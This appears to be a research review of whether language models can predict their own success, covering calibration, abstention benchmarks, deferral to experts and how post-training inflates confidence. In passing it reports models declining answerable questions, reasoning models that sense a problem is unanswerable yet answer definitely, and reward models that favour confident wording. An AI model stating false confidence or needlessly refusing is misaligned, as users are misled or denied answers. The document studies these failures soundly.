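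All ten set-ups were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose in the early steps, as they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Four of the ten set-ups, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or AUROC.

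Newer agents tested on harder tasks do not look much better at predicting success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which require changes to about four files on average. They asked a second copy of each model to estimate the chance of success at different stages. Before the attempt, this copy could read the project's files but not run or change anything. After the attempt, it reviewed the finished code.

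| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made beforehand had a higher AUROC for all three models, although they used less information. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer and distracts it from what makes the task difficult. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it did not know the exact name of a browser setting, then 82% after seeing code that looked sensible but was wrong.

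Estimates made partway through were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. Confidence fell by almost the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop did not show which attempts were going wrong. In contrast, confidence rose in the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested. The results may differ because a separate copy of Opus 4.5 did the judging.

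An estimate of success can also work for one purpose and fail for another. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on repeated runs of simulated household tasks. The model's confidence in the first few steps distinguished well between tasks with different outcomes (AUROC 0.825), but much less well between successful and failed runs of the same task (0.606). Some of that gap is unavoidable because runs of the same task start identically and at first differ only by chance. Early confidence therefore reflected which task the agent had far more than how the attempt was going. That is the right thing to estimate when deciding who should take on a task, provided the estimate reflects this particular agent's chances of success.

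### Asking for confidence before the answer

If producing an answer makes a model more confident, asking for the estimate first should help. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls this method Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. One prompt shows the model ten multiple-choice questions and asks how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. A separate prompt asks for the answers. The study tested three models from 2024 on nine sets of questions, covering physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level.

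The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) over the nine sets. In the first method, the model gives an answer and a confidence for one question at a time. In the second, it sees ten questions, answers them and then estimates how many answers are right. The second method differs from the answer-free method only in the order of answering and estimating, so it is the fairer comparison.

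| Model | One question, answer first | Ten questions, answers first | Ten questions, estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The answer-free estimate reduced the error by 46% for Llama, 58% for Claude and 43% for GPT-4o compared with the first method. These averages come from the results for the individual sets. The paper's column of averages swaps Claude's and GPT-4o's figures, which gives GPT-4o the 58% reduction.

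The improvement came on hard questions. On expert-level physics, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.434 to 0.211. On college biology, where Llama got about 90% right, its error rose from 0.014 to 0.171, which suggests that the method lowers confidence on all questions and leaves models underconfident on easy ones. Xu and colleagues found that Llama's and Claude's estimates still varied little with difficulty, and that only GPT-4o's tracked difficulty noticeably better.

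An estimate of six out of ten also doesn't show which four questions to pass to an expert. It could help someone decide whether a model should handle a whole category of work, such as a hospital's routine chemistry queries. Dividing individual questions between a model and an expert requires an estimate for each question.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

For the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, replacing a few for two models released later. A model could therefore do well by recognizing which problems are hard for language models in general, so the experiment does not show whether its estimates reflect self-knowledge.

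Researchers can test a model for self-knowledge by training it to predict which questions it will answer correctly and training a second model, on the same record, to predict the first model's results. If the first model has access to information about itself that the second lacks, it should predict better.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in 2025) tested whether Llama 3 70B could predict its own success on MMLU exam questions better than Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size, could. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama was right about itself 77.6% of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama 78.2% of the time. Llama showed no advantage, but the comparison is crude because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

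When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen scores 83.5% on MMLU, so it can answer more of the questions correctly and spot more of the wrong answers. On this task, knowing more about the subject helped more than being the model that gave the answer.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. It predicted its own correctness better after this training (AUROC 0.867) than after training on its own record alone (0.835), though the combined records also contained more examples. More tellingly, this general predictor reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a model whose record was not in the training data, while a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini reached 0.853. Much of what makes one model's answer look right or wrong evidently applies to others. However, these predictors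 saw the answers, so their scores measure how well they judge finished work, not how well they predict success in advance.

One reason for such results is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of seven to nine billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A model that perfectly predicted its own successes on the factual questions would therefore also predict another model's correctly about 80% of the time, without knowing anything specific about that model.

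Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions on which the models differed. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Across all questions, a probe reading that model's own activations was usually no better than one reading another model's. On factual questions where the two models differed, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for all three models, but they gave none on mathematics. The researchers suggest that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, which shows up in its activations as it searches for the answer.

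The test on disagreements somewhat favors the model's own activations. Any information about what the other model knows is misleading here, because the test includes only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The 5% is therefore evidence of some self-knowledge, but it probably overstates how much that knowledge would help on an ordinary mix of questions.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

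Training can greatly improve models' predictions of their own accuracy, but what the models learn may not be what their developers intended. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, measured as the probability they give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, a probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 on topics held out of training. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of stated estimates.

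To see what the probe was tracking, the researchers then compared its estimates with accuracy and with output consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. On new medical topics, the probe's estimates for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the held-out problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

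Across all ten models, estimates followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data and consistency on less similar questions. Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when given science or medical questions. Yax and colleagues liken the first kind of estimate to that of an outside observer who has seen the model's results on a topic, and the second to a reading of the model's own state. The second kind carries over to new subjects but cannot detect errors the model makes confidently. Those errors are especially troublesome in a comparison with an expert, because nothing would prompt the model to hand the question over. The study tested only small models answering without reasoning, so it is unclear whether larger reasoning models have the same limit.

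*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests more broadly whether models can predict their own behavior. Its benchmark has nine kinds of question, including how likely the model is to answer a problem correctly and whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. The paper compares 18 models with a simple rule based only on each model's overall pattern of behavior. For example, if a change to the prompt alters a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so the model must score above 95% to show skill.

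By this measure, the models had some skill but fell well short of the maximum. In one example, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that it would not change their answer of 623. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

Reinforcement learning on such questions raised the overall skill of three open-weight models on held-out material. Zeng and colleagues then ran the self-knowledge test on a task that asks how likely a change to the prompt is to alter the answer. A Qwen model trained on Llama's behavior predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. In a pairing of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, however, models had an advantage in predicting themselves. The researchers conclude that the models learned to predict behavior, but found no consistent evidence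 that the models drew on their own internal states to do so.

Other recent results on predicting behavior mostly agree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on records of their own behavior and of each other's, and found that each was as predictable to the other as to itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models' behavior from their measured histories with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models reading their own histories. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different method and found the reverse. A model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior more than explanations written by other models did, even stronger ones. Some of that advantage may come from a model's access to its own reasoning, but it also appeared in the one family of models that did not reason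 at length. None of the three studies concerns whether answers are right, so they are only indirect evidence about p.

### Why difficulty does not show who is better

A sense of difficulty is useful for predicting failure, but it does much less for a comparison with an expert, who may find the same questions hard. Suppose that d is the chance that a capable answerer, human or machine, gets a question right. Write the model's chance as p = d + m and the expert's as h = d + e, where m and e are the amounts by which each does better or worse than d. Then

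h − p = e − m.

General difficulty cancels out when the model's chance of success is compared with the expert's. If a question becomes harder and both chances fall by 0.3, the case for consulting the expert is as strong as before. Chances must stay between 0 and 1, so the cancellation is only approximate for very easy or very hard questions.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Half are open problems in medicine, which an expert gets right 40% of the time. The other half concern a local hospital procedure that is rare in the model's training data, and the expert gets 90% of those right. If a correct answer earns one point and each consultation deducts 0.05 points, the model scores 50 on average by keeping all 100 questions and 20 + 45 − 5 = 60 by handing them all over. Keeping the first half and handing over the second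 scores 25 + 45 − 2.5 = 67.5. The model can't identify this split from its estimates of its own chances, even though they are accurate, because they are the same for both halves.

To do better, the model would need to detect that its chance of answering the hospital questions correctly is low for a reason that does not affect the expert. That would be information about m, the part of its reliability specific to it. In the studies above, m was hard to detect, though traces of it appeared in factual recall. A record of the model's past results by topic can also reveal m, even if the model has no self-knowledge.

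A model's sense of difficulty is more useful for choosing between its own answer and an expert's when the two find different questions hard. It is all the model needs if the expert is equally accurate on every question, but it is nearly useless for this choice if experts struggle with the same questions as models. Ashuach and colleagues measured agreement only between models, and Barkan and colleagues had no human programmers attempt their tasks. Measuring how much experts and models struggle with the same questions requires both to answer the same set.

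## Declining to answer when unsure

A model that can roughly estimate its chance of being right can decline questions it would probably get wrong. Researchers call this selective answering and measure it with two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A model can reach a very low selective risk by answering very few questions, so neither number is very informative without the other.

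### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. In a ranking of its answers from most to least confident, the wrong ones come fifth, eighth and tenth. With a minimum confidence for answering, the model gives the answers at the top of the ranking and declines the remaining questions.

| Answers kept | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
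| 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible minimum confidence. If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the curve would be roughly flat at 30%. If every right answer ranked above every wrong one, the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then climb to 30%. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so rescaling the model's percentages leaves it unchanged.

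The curve shows which trade-offs are available, and the cost of an error determines which one to choose. Say a right answer earns one point, a declined question earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with a chance p of being right expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive when

p > k ÷ (1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer earns, as in the coding contracts, a model gains on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%.

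### Why good abstention is not good comparison

Unlike the rule for deferring, this bar does not depend on h, the human's chance of being right. For example, a model with a 75% bar and accurate estimates of its own chances declines a question when it is 60% sure of its answer, even if the only human available has a 40% chance of being right. It answers when it is 90% sure, even if a specialist has a 97% chance. If each error loses three points, the options have these values:

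| Model's chance | Human's chance | Nobody answers | Model answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0 | −0.60 | −1.40 |
| 90% | 97% | 0 | +0.60 | +0.88 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right should decline if the question can go unanswered. But the user often asks a human instead and acts on the reply. If the human has only a 40% chance of being right, declining has left the user with a worse answer. When the model has a 90% chance of being right, the specialist's answer is worth 0.28 points more than the model's, so the model should hand the question over if the consultation costs less than that.

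A test of abstention would mark both of the model's decisions as correct. Good abstention is evidence that the model has a useful estimate of p and acts on it, which a comparison with a human also requires. But a model could pass the test perfectly while knowing nothing about the human, so good abstention is not evidence of good comparative judgement.

### Does confidence cause models to decline?

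A model may have a usable sense of its own reliability but fail to act on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers from Google DeepMind and Princeton tested whether confidence drives the decision to decline. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its confidence in the option it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to decline. The new prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had a correct option.

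In the first round, GPT-4o had to choose an answer and got 63.7% of the questions right. When it was also given the option to decline, it declined 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or wording. At 77% confidence, it was as likely to decline as to answer. Around that point, each ten-point rise in confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to decline.

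GPT-4o's decisions about whether to answer followed its confidence, but too loosely to lower its error rate much. When it could decline, it answered only 43.4% of questions, and its error rate on those (selective risk) was 30.9%, compared with 36.3% when it answered every question. Per 1,000 questions, it declined 337 that it would have answered correctly and 229 that it would have answered incorrectly. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than these decisions did, with an AUROC of 0.90 on other questions from the same source. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal variance, keeping only the most confident 43.4% of answers would have left an error rate of about 6%.

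That estimate is rough, but the gap is large. The prompt may explain part of it, since GPT-4o was invited to look for questions with no right option rather than questions it was unsure about. The kind of confidence that models act on may explain another part. When the researchers asked each model to rate its answer in words, the rating helped predict what it would decline, even after controlling for its token probabilities. Yet the ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

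To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its best answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was slight. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first, which gave them a pattern they could add to Gemma's activations to raise its confidence or subtract to lower it. On 500 other questions, Gemma declined 66.5% when they lowered its confidence the most and 7.0% when they raised it the most.

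This is good evidence that something inside Gemma that resembles confidence affects whether it declines, but weaker evidence that uncertainty about the answer is the cause. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline, so the pattern partly reflects its inclination to decline. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining towards the answers, but that measure also overlaps with the outcome it is supposed to explain.

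The steering experiment also shows that Gemma gained little accuracy by declining more questions. At the low-confidence setting, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the high-confidence setting, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. This implies that it got about half of the extra questions right, which is not much worse than its accuracy on the questions it answered at the low-confidence setting.

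Instructions can change how confident a model must be before it answers, but the effect is sensitive to wording. In the last part of the study, the prompt told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level. The wording used for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the stated level reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and picked one that made Gemma decline everything at a level of 100%. The alternative to answering was to consult an oracle with perfect knowledge, so the experiment did not test how models decide when the helper can be wrong.

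### How often current models decline

The most widely reported figures on declining to answer come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025), a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, with short, exact answers that only an expert in the field should know. Models answer without search or other tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

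The main score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. The prompt doesn't mention this, so the level of caution is left to each model. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch.

The benchmark's hallucination rate has an unusual definition:

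hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right, while selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the answers it gave. Two models from the launch results show how different the two measures can be. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures, and the last row leaves out partially correct answers.

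| | GPT-5 (high effort) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 39% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 49% | 22% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 56% | 58% |

Haiku declined far more often than GPT-5 and gave less than half as many wrong answers. But when it answered, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. A user who receives an answer from Haiku therefore has no more reason to trust it than an answer from GPT-5, despite Haiku's much lower hallucination rate.

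The rate has since fallen sharply at OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still gave a wrong answer to about half of the questions it failed to get right. A model can lower its hallucination rate simply by declining more often, but it then gives fewer right answers, as GPT-4o did in the multiple-choice experiment. Astra's accuracy was four points higher than Sol's, so it missed fewer questions, and its total number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 44%.

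Some other developers' models have much lower rates. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. These rates are not directly comparable with Astra's 51%, which comes from the earlier set of questions.

On the new leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but Carbon, which declines to answer more often, has the top score, 54 to Fable 5.1's 46. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon comes out ahead because the benchmark subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted less than about half a point, Fable 5.1 would come out ahead. Someone who checks every answer anyway might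 reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, and someone who acts on answers unchecked should prefer Carbon.

A low hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate of any model, at 1%. The scores also don't show whether a model declines questions that a particular person could answer, since no experts took the test. Jackson and colleagues intended every question to be answerable by someone, but a tax lawyer could not be expected to answer the anatomy questions.

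Developers' own reports are less informative about declining. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra is less likely than Sol to make any error and less likely to repeat the flagged one. Either improvement could come from knowing more or from declining more, so these results can't confirm the fall from 92% to 51%.

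The closest thing to an abstention test in OpenAI's section on deception gives the model a task that would normally need a web search while the search tool is unavailable. The test measures how often the model's final message doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. This fits the benchmark result, but an unavailable tool is much easier to notice than a gap in one's own knowledge.

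### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

The AA-Omniscience questions all have answers, but many real questions can't be answered as the user phrases them. A dog owner might ask how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. Medical knowledge can't make up for the missing weight, so the only good response is to say that it is needed to calculate the dose.

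Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use that example to introduce *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out necessary facts or don't make clear what the user wants. The benchmark counts a model as abstaining if it avoids a definite answer, which it can do by asking for clarification or pointing out the problem. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

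Results for 20 models varied widely between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information. Llama models with 405 billion parameters were hardly better than those with 8 billion. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models did worse than the ordinary chat models they were built from, abstaining 24% less on average. Giving a reasoning model more room to think improved its accuracy on answerable questions but not its abstention, and on some sets it abstained less.

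The reasoning models often seemed to notice the problem. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models given unsolvable problems likewise had some internal grasp that the problems could not be solved but failed to say so. In AbstentionBench, an instruction that listed when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them refuse many more answerable questions.

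AbstentionBench used an automatic judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, to decide whether a model had abstained. Its figures are also out of date, because it tested models from 2024 and early 2025. But the difficulty persisted in May 2026, when Sadi and colleagues ran their test of incomplete questions. The models asked for clarification on about a third of them, and these requests mostly replaced right answers. The share answered correctly fell from 59.9% on the complete questions to 31.8% on the incomplete ones, while the share answered wrongly fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%. When the models did answer an incomplete question, they mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions only 5.7% of the time.

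Models' failure to recognize when they are unsure is most worrying in medicine, where their exam results make them look like a match for doctors. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) reports that models reach expert-level accuracy on medical exams but have significant gaps in recognizing the limits of their knowledge. The models also had trouble adjusting their confidence and identifying problems that contained too little information to solve.

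*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint that tests GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5 on 1,373 questions from the same benchmark, argues against treating these abilities as one. A model might give higher confidence to its right answers and still fail to detect that the correct option is missing, or detect it and answer anyway. This is plausible given GPT-4o's results on factual questions, where its confidence was informative but it used that confidence poorly when deciding whether to decline. A good AUROC on medical questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer when a case lacks a crucial fact.

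When choosing between a model and an expert, why a question is unanswerable matters as much as whether it is. If nobody knows the answer, consulting an expert only adds a fee. If a question about a dog's prednisone dose omits the dog's weight, the vet who wrote the prescription probably has it on file, which makes the vet the better source even if the model knows more about prednisone. A model that replies "I don't know" to both questions gets full marks for abstention, but only the dog owner would benefit from calling an expert.

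## How training makes models overconfident, and what corrects it

Pre-training leaves a model's token probabilities fairly accurate, and most of the miscalibration arises later. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) of six models by about 0.13. Putting the questions in the chat format that people normally use added another 0.03.

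### What text prediction does to confidence

Pre-training adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose "rain" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 from predicting whether that word comes next. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.76. Matching the true frequency gives the lowest loss, so training moves the model's probabilities towards it.

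*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a version of this argument. It considers all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and defines δ as the difference between how often they appear in the model's output and in the training data. If δ is large, multiplying all those probabilities by one constant would lower the loss, so a model that has reached a minimum of the loss must have a small δ. A small δ is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold.

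A model with accurate probabilities can still produce false statements. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the best prediction gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is calibrated. But a model that has to continue the sentence "Her birthday is" will pick a date, and it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. Any model that generates text can also sort statements into valid and invalid ones, by checking whether it gives them more than a certain probability. If e is the error rate of that sorting on an even mix of valid and invalid statements, then

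share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2e − (valid responses ÷ invalid responses) − δ.

For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model can't tell right dates from wrong ones at all, e is close to one half and nearly every birthday it generates is false. For arbitrary facts like these, the share of generated answers that are false should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

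The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, so real models should do worse. It still allows for language models that don't make things up. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like ordinary text, so its δ is large. Post-training could in principle move a model in that direction.

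Pre-trained models are also well calibrated only in their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the six pre-trained models rate each of the four options in MMLU exam questions. The ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.19 when the researchers used the probability of "true", and from 0.17 to 0.52 when they asked for a percentage. Predicting the next token never requires a model to put its own success rate into words. After post-training, in the chat format, the percentages were less well calibrated in every model, with an ECE between 0.41 and 0.71.

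### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

Many developers compare their models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With a chance p of being right, answering is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

points on average, and declining is worth 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday at 1 in 365.

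Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up with models that guess when they work to improve scores on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that knows 60 of 100 answers and admits that it doesn't know the rest scores 60. A model that knows the same 60 and guesses the rest, with a 10% chance of being right each time, scores 64 on average and ranks higher, despite giving 36 wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular tests the team examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that gives partial credit, though an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a flawed answer. In one of the team's own trials, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chat model, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday when asked to answer only if it knew.

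Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence an examiner wants a model to have before it answers. With that penalty as k, the earlier rule for answering, p > k ÷ (1 + k), becomes p > t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The paper's text gives 2 for the 75% case, but its formula gives 3.) At 75%, a model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

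Kalai and colleagues also want the test instructions to state the confidence threshold. AA-Omniscience doesn't state one, and its ranking of Gemini 4 Carbon above Claude Fable 5.1 depends on the penalty it uses. With a stated threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by answering more freely when the penalty for errors is lower.

This explains why a model would answer a question it should decline, but it doesn't fully explain overconfidence, because a model that guesses and adds "I'm about 10% sure" gets the same points as one that guesses and claims to be certain. Kalai and colleagues also report no experiment in which changing the grading made a model less overconfident. Studies that train models and measure their confidence afterwards provide better evidence on the effect of rewards.

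### Training on human ratings

To train an assistant on human preferences, developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model adds 0.3 points for confident wording whether or not the answer is right, the assistant can raise its score on every answer by sounding confident.

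Reward models seem to be biased toward confidence. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that they often favor highly confident responses whether or not they are correct. Leng and colleagues proposed retraining reward models to give high scores only when confidence and correctness agree. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of this method on trivia questions. They had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.35 for a model without the method. The paper proposes a rival method, but its comparison suggests that correcting the reward model's bias is not enough to make a model well calibrated.

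Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a second mechanism, "preference collapse". When preference training concentrates probability on the response people like most, other answers that might be right lose probability. The model's token probabilities then show more certainty than its knowledge justifies.

Researchers have also suspected that training models to please users damages calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and −1 for contradicting it. After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured the model's confidence on 1,000 MMLU questions from its token probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training and 0.099 after ordinary training on trivia. That large a difference from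 the untrained model would arise by chance about 38% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish the calibration collapse claimed in the paper's title.

The experiment also couldn't have shown that agreement was the cause, because the reward included a bonus of up to 0.5 points for confident wording, which might raise confidence by itself. Sahoo suggests that the effect was small because the model tended to reject the planted answer, which it corrected in two of three sampled prompts before training. A longer experiment might find a larger effect, but for now the main evidence that human ratings cause overconfidence is reward models' preference for confident wording.

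Some of the resulting errors are easy to correct after training. Sahoo fitted an adjustment to the four option probabilities on 200 graded questions and applied it to the other 800. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model that had learned to agree from 0.107 to 0.042. Both sets of questions came from the same five subjects, so an organization would need to grade questions like its own to make a similar correction.

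### Training on checked answers

When training models on mathematics, programming and factual questions, developers can replace human ratings with an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence.

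Damani and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance. ECE fell only because the model got more questions right while, in all likelihood, claiming near certainty about all of them. A model that claims 100% confidence in every answer and gets 63% right has an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures they report.

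On six other sets of questions, training hardly changed accuracy (53.3% to 53.9%) but raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. Training on mathematics problems also raised ECE on five unrelated sets, from 0.45 to 0.49. These increases are modest because the pre-trained model was already bad at stating its confidence.

A reward for correctness is the same whatever percentage the model states, so by itself it neither favors nor corrects a claim of 100%. Damani and colleagues note that the trained model typically settles on an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer's tokens when it writes them out. The same process might also raise the model's stated confidence, although they did not test that.

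The reinforcement learning algorithm can add to overconfidence even when the reward favors accurate probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO scores several of the model's responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

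In one experiment, a model predicted the probabilities of chance events, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to what actually happened. On average, this reward is highest for the true probability, as it is in pre-training. But dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of predictions can make an overconfident prediction score better. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 prediction gets a slightly higher reward when the event happens and a much lower one when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these two gaps the same size, so the 0.9 prediction scores better on average because the event happens more often than not.

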